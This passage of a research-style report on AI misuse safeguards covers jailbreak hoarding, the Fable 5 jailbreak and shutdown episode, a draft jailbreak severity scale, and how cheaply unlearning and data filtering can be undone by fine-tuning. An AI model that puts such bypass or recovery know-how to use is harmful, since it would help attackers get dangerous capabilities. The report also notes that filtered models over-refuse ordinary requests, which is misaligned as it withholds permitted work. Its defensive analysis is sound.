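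Attackers may also have a reason to wait. *Hoarding* a jailbreak means keeping it secret and unused until a more capable model makes it more valuable. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* explains the choice with a simple model. Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life, the time in which its chance of still working falls by half. Let τ be the time in which AI capability doubles, and suppose that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months, compared with using it at once, is:

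U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor shrinks as the attacker waits, because the jailbreak may stop working. The second grows as models improve. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative

The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, based on measurements by the research organisation METR of the length of tasks that AI can complete. If a jailbreak's half-life is one year, the attacker should wait 13 months before using it, which almost doubles the expected value. If the half-life is under three months, the attacker should use it immediately. The essay cites an estimate that unknown flaws in ordinary software survive for a median of about five years. An attacker should hold a jailbreak with that half-life for nearly seven years.

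A developer can't repair a jailbreak it has never seen, so attackers can still gain from hoarding jailbreaks even when repairs are quick. How long an unused jailbreak keeps working depends on how soon someone else finds it or a general improvement happens to block it. Finding more jailbreaks in-house should therefore discourage hoarding more than responding faster to reports would.

The model assumes the attacker has one chance to use the jailbreak, whereas a real attacker could use it sparingly now and still have it later. It also assumes the same half-life whether or not the attacker uses the jailbreak, although the author notes that use makes discovery more likely. The author argues from incentives and thinks it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no observed case.

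If people often hoard jailbreaks, a low rate of reported jailbreaks is weak evidence that the safeguards are strong. Jailbreaks would also cluster after the release of a much more capable model, so the steady rate assumed in the exposed-share formula would be wrong when it matters most.

### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 one of the world's most capable models went offline for more than two weeks because of a single reported jailbreak. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, was more heavily guarded than Claude Mythos 5, which was for a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

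Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of red-teaming in which no tester found a universal jailbreak. The company expected someone to find one eventually. It planned to limit what narrow jailbreaks could do, make universal ones resource-intensive to develop, and monitor for successful attacks. It also began keeping customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

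CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement only if the jailbreak unlocked too narrow a range of cyber capabilities to count as universal.

Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on June 11. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

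At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received an export-control order. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

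#### The dispute over the order

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. Other officials called the order a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. An official said it covered only Anthropic because no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level of capability.

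Anthropic objected to the process and disputed the danger. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to withdraw the model, with no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

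The news outlet Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish why they suspected this. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. If the suspicion was correct, attackers were using the jailbreak before Anthropic could repair it; otherwise, the only known use was by researchers.

Outside critics mostly objected to how the government had acted. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and said he could not tell whether it came from hostility to Anthropic or from extreme caution about national security. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage labs from being open with the government. CNAS was more sympathetic to the government's need to act but argued that the government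 lacked a standing process for reproducing a reported jailbreak, testing it on other models and judging its severity. Politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as a warning about depending on American AI companies.

#### What weaker models could do

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether other models could match the results in Amazon's report. Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were among the weaker models that found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The outputs in Amazon's report therefore added almost nothing to residual risk.

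Those tests don't show what else the jailbreak could have unlocked. A technique that produces easy finds in a first demonstration might produce harder ones with more effort. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no capability unique to Mythos and reached only one borderline behaviour. The most direct check would be to use the technique on problems that Mythos can solve and weaker models can't. If the guarded model failed to solve them, Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor would be much harder to dispute.

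Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, while the administration seems to have given more weight to what the model could do if the jailbreak bypassed more of its safeguards. The administration's concern is reasonable while nobody knows how much a jailbreak can unlock, but it becomes weaker as testing makes that clearer.

### The safety margin

Much of the disagreement was about what Fable 5's classifiers were supposed to block. In early July, Anthropic published four categories of use. The classifiers are meant to block *prohibited* uses, such as writing ransomware, and *high-risk dual-use* work, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do. They are meant to allow *benign* work, such as debugging. The fourth category, *low-risk dual use*, includes finding vulnerabilities that other available models can find. Anthropic would like to allow much of this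 work but blocks a large fraction of it as a safety margin.

The margin exists because a classifier can't separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly. The developer has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Suppose that a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. At a lenient setting, the classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. At a strict setting, it blocks 99% and 5%. The strict setting stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.)

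A wide margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. A disguise that makes requests look only slightly safer may get a borderline request through while a plainly dangerous one remains blocked. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as this minor kind.

But a wide margin makes the count of jailbreaks harder to interpret. Anyone who gets a blocked but harmless request answered has technically bypassed the safeguards. Widening the margin blocks more of these requests, so reported jailbreaks may rise while harm falls. In the exposed-share formula, λ should therefore count only jailbreaks that reach the harmful core.

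#### Repair and return

Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop variations on the technique. The company says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

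The repair also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* had already described Fable 5's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Resilient Cyber's essay recounts asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and getting the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

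The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Because the order had taken Fable 5 offline, the public could have used the jailbreak for three days at most. If the model had stayed online until the controls ended, they could have used it for up to three weeks. The shutdown therefore reduced exposure to this jailbreak, but it also stopped all legitimate use for 18 days, and the technique's known results were available from other models.

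#### Finds since the return

At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and FAR.AI's tests in July did not find one either. Resilient Cyber mentions an "alleged" jailbreak by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker. Trim's attack tool is more worrying because someone was selling access to jailbroken models instead of demonstrating a weakness.

Jailbreaks still sometimes work on newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, the estimate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These are rates per attempt and don't show how many successful attacks were universal, so they can't be converted into λ.

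### Scoring severity

After the episode, Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks. They borrowed the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The draft *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

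Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other available models. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many distinct targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
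- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

They then add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level, for example if a repair is unlikely soon, but they cannot lower it. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

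Anthropic rates jailbreaks on a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Its example of a CJS-0 jailbreak is one that produces an attack found in common tutorials, and its example of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

#### Log4Shell then and now

Anthropic also imagines a jailbroken model that discovers Log4Shell, a real and very serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. The score depends on when the model finds it:

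| Axis | December 2021, before other tools could find it | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | 0, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique finds only this flaw | Scoring has stopped |
| Ease of weaponization | Depends on the skill and effort required | Scoring has stopped |
| Discoverability | Full if the technique is public, 0 if confidential | Scoring has stopped |
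| Result | Above CJS-0, with good reason to raise it further | CJS-0 |

If the technique found only Log4Shell, required great skill and stayed confidential, capability gain would be the only axis with a substantial score. The sum could then understate the danger of such a widespread flaw. The draft allows for this by listing a novel critical vulnerability in widely deployed software as a reason to raise the level.

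The model does the same thing in 2021 and today, but the score falls to zero because other tools can now do it too. The Amazon find would probably score CJS-0 for the same reason, if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. A shared scale would have narrowed the June dispute to whether attackers could already do this without Fable 5, which testers can check, though the scale alone would not have settled it.

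### Can a severity score feed a risk estimate?

The four axes correspond fairly well to inputs of the uplift model. Capability gain is close to the difference between *P(t)* and *N(t)*, the chances of success with and without the model. Breadth indicates how many of an attacker's requests one jailbreak unlocks. Ease of weaponization and discoverability together affect both how many attackers can use the jailbreak and *E(r)*, the time an attacker loses to evasion.

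Adding the scores discards much of this information. Expected harm is the product of quantities such as the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. Adding scores can replace multiplying these quantities only if each extra point multiplies risk by the same factor on every axis. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" but doesn't specify a factor. One CJS-4 jailbreak is as bad as nine at CJS-2 if each level is three times as serious as the last, or as bad as 100 if each level is ten times as serious. A developer should therefore keep the four separate scores for a risk estimate and use the combined level mainly to decide what to repair first.

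A jailbreak's discoverability score is misleading when a hostile group has already found the jailbreak and kept it secret. A technique that took months of specialist work to find scores 0, even though the group can already use it. The low score then reflects the risk from everyone except the people most likely to cause harm.

A severity level also doesn't measure how often or for how long attackers will use a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber describes the same problem with CVSS. For years, security teams used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, although research found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a decision process that considers more context. The separate Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within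 30 days.

An equivalent for jailbreaks would require records of real use, which developers hold. When someone reports a jailbreak, a developer can search stored conversations for earlier uses and estimate when the exposure began. Anthropic retains Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, so it can search only the most recent month. If an attacker had used the jailbreak for 90 days, the search would miss the first 60.

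The choice of scale also changes which jailbreaks look worst. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses an earlier score from 0 to 10, with 40% of the weight on how many companies and models a jailbreak affects. The rest depends on how well it works across subjects and how dangerous its outputs are. A jailbreak with full marks on those two factors scores 10 if it affects all five of five companies and all ten of ten models, but 6.65 if it affects only one of each. That ranking makes sense for judging the danger to the whole industry. For the uplift from one release, the order could be reversed, because a jailbreak that unlocks only the strongest model may give attackers help they can't get elsewhere.

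Unlike Anthropic's draft, the scale that CNAS proposes has an axis for whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. This matters for estimating harm because a jailbreak that fails after one answer gives little help with an attack that takes hundreds of steps.

Developers currently have most of the control over severity ratings and repairs. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that laboratories listen to FAR.AI's reports but contest their severity, set repair timelines alone and don't guarantee action. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber argues that a severity scale would be more credible if an independent standards group ran it instead of the companies whose models it rates. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across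 capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating in November 2026. The Forum is an industry body, so its proposal may produce a common scale without resolving the conflict of interest.

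## What remains after unlearning or data filtering

After unlearning or data filtering, a released model usually keeps some of the targeted capability, which anyone can use without special effort. Further training may restore more of it. The *recovery cost* is the data, computing and effort that this training takes.

The effort needed to restore a capability matters mainly for open-weight models and stolen weights, because a user of a hosted model usually can't retrain it freely. As with the search for a universal jailbreak, someone only has to do this work once. The retrained model keeps the capability, and whoever retrained it can share the new weights.

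### Unlearning and its undoing

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method from 2024, is the one that researchers most often use as a comparison for newer ones. The developer first collects a *forget set* of text on the dangerous subject and a *retain set* of other text. Further training then changes the patterns of activity inside the model. On the forget set, it pushes the activity toward a random vector, so that the model's processing of the subject turns into noise. On the retain set, it penalises any departure from the original activity. In outline, training minimises:

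Loss = distance(activity on forget text, random vector) + α × distance(activity on retain text, original activity)

A larger α protects the model's other abilities better but erases less.

The simplest way to test unlearning is to question the model on the subject it was meant to forget. Researchers often use WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark on dual-use biology whose questions are harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so a model that has forgotten the subject should score about 25%, while its scores on unrelated subjects should stay the same. RMU and similar methods can do well on this test. But a low score shows only that the model doesn't produce the right answers, and it could still hold the knowledge in a form it no longer uses.

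Researchers therefore also test the model as an attacker might, by *fine-tuning* it, or training it briefly on text about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford did this with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model whose medical knowledge had never been removed. Just after unlearning, the RMU model was much worse at medicine than models trained on filtered data, but it improved almost as soon as fine-tuning began. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the medical tokens blanked out needed 13 times as much text to catch up as the RMU model did.

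### Hidden or absent

The usual explanation is that unlearning hides knowledge instead of deleting it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, "creating the illusion that they have been modified". A little more training removes the wrapper and exposes those abilities again.

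Fast relearning alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still in the model, since a capable model might learn a new subject quickly. A better test is to fine-tune the model on unrelated text. If the knowledge comes back, it must already have been in the model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then tested them on dual-use biology. Models treated with *circuit breaking*, a relative of RMU that also redirects internal activity, quickly regained their biology scores, while models trained without the biology texts did not improve.

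This also means that users could bring back the dangerous knowledge by accident, for example when a company downloads an unlearned model and adapts it to its own documents.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. Their filter has two stages:

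1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on dual-use biology. A simple text search then checks every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training data, which is the case for about 92%.
2. A small classifier reads each of the remaining documents and estimates how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The developer discards those above a chosen threshold.

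The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model because it read so few documents. The researchers also trained a model with a more cautious filter, which skipped the second stage and removed every document the text search had caught, 8.4% of those in the main part of training. This filter discarded many harmless documents too, but neither filter measurably harmed the models' unrelated abilities.

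The filtered models did no better than chance on questions they had to answer without a list of options. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. After this training, the filtered models still performed worse than the unfiltered one, which is the strongest published evidence that a model can lack knowledge rather than just fail to show it.

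O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as a large obstacle in itself, because someone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the greater difficulty, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

#### When the facts are in the prompt

Filtering removed facts from the models but not the ability to read and use those facts when someone supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them in two ways. In the "closed-book" test, the model saw only the question. In the "open-book" test, it also saw the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as the unfiltered model did.

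Circuit breaking was complementary because it disrupts how a model processes the subject, wherever the facts come from. Models with both treatments resisted the open-book test and most fine-tuning. None of the models resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the abstract.

This weakness is serious for models that can search the web, as most leading ones now can. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model with a search tool adds little if the attacker could have run the same search. This is convincing for a question with a one-line answer, but much less so when the work consists of finding 50 papers, noticing which ones conflict and applying them to a failed experiment, because a novice can't do that with a search engine alone.

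### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford's token filter keeps more harmless text than a document filter, but it requires labels for individual tokens, and no large set of these exists. The researchers created their own labels with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They kept 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also labelled neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, so that the labels would cover "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

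That procedure is too slow to run on a whole training collection, so the researchers used it to label only a sample. They then trained a much smaller classifier on that sample to label the rest.

The researchers trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had more effect on larger ones. They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is 100 if a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 when they removed whole documents and more than 7,000 when they replaced each medical token with a blank marker. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep, fell slightly.

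The 7,000-fold slowdown comes from comparing models before anyone attacks them, whereas the 13-fold advantage over RMU comes from fine-tuning. The slowdown therefore doesn't make the capability 7,000 times harder to restore, and a developer who reported only that number would greatly exaggerate how durable the removal is.

Two things could reverse the trend with size. First, Rathi and Radford suggest that a very large model might pick up a subject from the few passages that a filter misses, because larger models learn from fewer examples. Second, when they flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter can compensate, but it also discards more of the harmless text.

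### Suppression during pretraining

Data filtering normally discards the documents it removes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, instead use them to train the model away from the unwanted subject while it learns everything else. They first remove the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they take one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them.

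They tested models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, again with medicine as the stand-in. For the largest model, they compared four treatments by how much each one worsened its answers to medical questions and how much medical text it took to undo the treatment. They counted a treatment as undone when the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Treatment | Extra loss on medical questions | Extra loss on biology questions | Tokens to recover |
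|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

(Loss measures how unlikely the model finds the correct answer, so a higher number means worse performance.)

The damage visible at release is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to recover a capability. RMU did the most damage to medical answers, but an attacker could undo it with about a fourteenth of the text needed to undo suppression. In another of Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the model looked far worse at medicine when ordinary training and suppression shared the optimiser's running record of past updates, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

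Suppression was also more durable in larger models. Undoing it took 0.39 million tokens for the smallest model and 2.09 million for the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and every treatment failed under the attacks Glarou and Jaggi ran.

These token counts can't be compared directly with the one in *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered models resisted recovery for 305 million tokens of training, because the two studies measure recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stop when the model predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model that has had no extra training on them. Some of that improvement probably comes from learning how such papers are written, which takes much less text than learning the facts in them. *Deep Ignorance* tests whether the model can answer questions. A claim about how much training recovery takes means little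 unless it includes what the model had to be able to do afterwards.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Filtering is also common in specialised biological models, whose developers usually publish the weights. A protein language model learns from the amino acid sequences that make up proteins, much as an ordinary language model learns from words. It can help scientists predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which could also help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous.

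*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on all available proteins with models trained on data without viral proteins. The team, which included several researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The strictest filter also removed proteins from other organisms that closely resembled viral ones, taking out a total of 4.8% of the data.

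Filtering viral proteins out of the training data reduced the benefit of model size only for viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's predictions of mutation effects in viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale from –1 to 1, while the filtered model's improved by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the filtered model improved as much as the unfiltered one. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models because they would have learned more from the missing data.

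The loss varied widely between viruses. Most of it came from the retroviruses (the family that includes HIV), where the unfiltered models had performed best. For the family that includes influenza, filtering barely changed the largest model's predictions of mutation effects. A developer who reported only the average loss could therefore claim to have removed a capability that remained almost intact for some of the viruses people worry about.

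The effect was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored every model's average performance, although a few individual tests did not recover fully. For the 3-billion-parameter models, this cost between $47 and $79. The missing data is public, so an attacker would not have to create it. Even without that data, some of the ability came back when the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its average score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, although an unfiltered model given the same training still scored much higher.

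### Putting a price on recovery

The computing part of recovery cost is easy to estimate. Fine-tuning takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so:

Computing cost = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ operations per hour × price per hour

Maiwald and colleagues assume that a leading graphics chip runs at 34% of its maximum speed, or roughly 1.2 billion billion operations an hour, and costs $4 an hour to rent. At the upper end of their estimate, the largest protein model needed 24 billion billion operations, which would take one chip about 20 hours and cost $79.

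Applying the same formula to Glarou and Jaggi's result, retraining a model with about a billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens would take less than a minute and cost about four cents. Suppression multiplied the cost of recovery by 20, but the cost without suppression was only a fifth of a cent.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. But that is the price of one of the paper's fine-tuning attacks, and *Deep Ignorance* reports that its models resisted those attacks. The price of fully recovering the filtered knowledge is unknown and probably higher. Even so, 100 times as much training would cost an attacker only about $5,000 in computing.

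The data could cost much more. Someone who wanted to restore knowledge of a truly dangerous subject would have to collect enough accurate documents on it and remove any errors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Anyone who did this would already have the facts, so the retrained model would mainly help with understanding and applying them. But for protein models, and for other subjects with large public archives, the data costs almost nothing.

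Recovery also takes skill, and many would-be attackers have never fine-tuned a model. This obstacle is shrinking because AI systems can now do much of the fine-tuning work. Once one person publishes the restored weights, others can also use them without that skill.

The studies disagree about whether filtering becomes more durable as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover the filtered capability, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The results differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, which makes any fixed amount of fine-tuning a smaller share, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. But in Glarou and Jaggi's tests of document filtering alone, even the absolute number of fine-tuning tokens needed fell slightly as models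 grew. If a little fine-tuning can restore a capability, a developer shouldn't assume that using a larger model will make up for it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and in November it published the weights. Before the release it had tried to reduce the model's hacking ability, and, unusually, it measured the result against a version without the reduction.

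Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises how Moonshot filtered security material out of training. The company noticed that its model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. It traced the improvement to security material in the general text used midway through training, and to security exercises in the later *reinforcement learning*, where a model practises tasks and training rewards success. It removed both for the public version and kept the general programming tasks.

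Moonshot then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts at each task to make the target program run code of the model's choice. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

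The additional training would therefore have raised the score by 57 points, and removing the security material prevented fewer than 10 of them, or about a sixth. The removal looks somewhat more effective when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. If each attempt were independent, an attack that needed five such exploits in a row would succeed 61% of the time without the removal and 35% with it. But a patient attacker can retry a failed step, which would narrow the gap.

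Moonshot aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own count it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. But an independent evaluation, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the released version did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5 for vetted partners in June. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level.

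Both results can be right, because the tests measure different skills. Moonshot's test measures writing a single exploit, the skill the removed material taught most directly. A cyber range also tests planning, keeping track of a long task and recovering from mistakes, which a model learns from ordinary programming work.

### Why skills are harder to remove than facts

The effect of a particular mutation in a particular virus may appear in only a dozen papers, and a model that is not trained on them is unlikely to work it out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well on this kind of knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. They contrast it with general tendencies, such as writing insults, which filtering has not reliably suppressed in other studies.

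Hacking lies somewhere between the two. Writing an exploit requires some specialised facts, but it also requires skills that good programmers use every day, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out how a program uses memory, testing a guess and finding out why it failed. Filtering out every text that teaches these skills would leave a model too bad at programming for any company to want to sell it.

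In a small comparison in the protein study, filtering did less damage to predictions of whether a mutated viral protein would remain stable than to predictions of whether it would still function for the virus. Stability depends largely on physical rules that apply to all proteins, so a model can learn them from non-viral proteins. Function depends more on the virus itself.

Kimi's predecessor, Kimi K3, complicates this account. In tests published by NIST, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Yet K3 was strong on general benchmarks, so hacking skill doesn't follow automatically from general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, and because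 Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, those answers would contain little about hacking. This explanation is speculative and relies on an allegation, but if it is correct, missing data did hold K3 back.

Moonshot's high remaining score could also have explanations other than general ability. K3.1 Pro was built on K3, and Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so anything K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining was still there. The filter may also have missed relevant material, and Moonshot has not described it in enough detail for anyone to check. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to filter the data from the start of pretraining and measure how much hacking ability still emerged, which would be extremely expensive at this scale.

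General ability probably explains a good part of the result, because the score more than doubled after Moonshot removed the security material. Biology may have the same problem. Troubleshooting a failing experiment draws heavily on ordinary laboratory knowledge, which filters deliberately keep. Removing facts about dangerous viruses could leave much of this troubleshooting ability intact, and the tests in *Deep Ignorance* were not designed to detect what remains.

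### What the tests miss

Most tests of removal use questions that stand in for dangerous tasks, and a model can sometimes answer them without the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option on WMDP-Bio scores 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version without options. Even after these changes, when they trained some models on deliberately false biology documents, scores often rose instead of falling further as they had expected. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions. Scores can therefore overstate what a model knows, and they can also understate the danger because the questions don't test planning, troubleshooting or the use of tools.

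The models in these experiments were also small. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model when it passed 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, only a few points above the score from always picking the longest option. That model had a much smaller store of dangerous knowledge to lose than a leading model would. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 400 times as many parameters as any model in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody knows whether the findings hold at that scale.

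Every fine-tuning result also depends on which attacks the researchers tried, because a model that resists those attacks may fail against a better one. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the worst case.

Filtering can also weaken other safeguards. Developers normally want a filtered model to refuse dangerous questions instead of inventing answers, but a model trained without data on a subject may have trouble recognising it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model trained on data with medical tokens blanked out refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests.

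Rathi and Radford think the second model learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough for refusing a whole subject but not for finer distinctions. In their tests, the filtered models' internal activity distinguished papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease less well than the unfiltered model's did. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about vaccines but refuse questions about making viruses more contagious would need that kind of distinction, and might have to rely on a separate classifier to make it.

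## Comparing the risk of gating with the risk of removal

A universal jailbreak gives attackers the full ability of a gated model, but only until the developer closes it. Removal leaves a weaker ability that attackers can use all year. To compare the two, a developer can express both as expected uplift per year, using three estimates for the same model and the same attackers:

- U(open) is the annual uplift if a universal jailbreak worked all year.
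- U(closed) is the annual uplift if no universal jailbreak ever worked. It is above zero because narrow jailbreaks still exist and some harmful requests get through.
- U(removed) is the annual uplift from a version of the model with the capability removed and no other safeguards.

"Open" and "closed" describe the gate here, not the weights. Let φ be the exposed share, the share of the year in which at least one universal jailbreak is usable. Then:

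Gated risk = φ × U(open) + (1 − φ) × U(closed)

Removal risk = U(removed)

Setting the two equal and solving for φ gives the break-even share:

Break-even φ = (U(removed) − U(closed)) ÷ (U(open) − U(closed))

Gating carries less risk below this share, and removal carries less above it.

### A worked break-even

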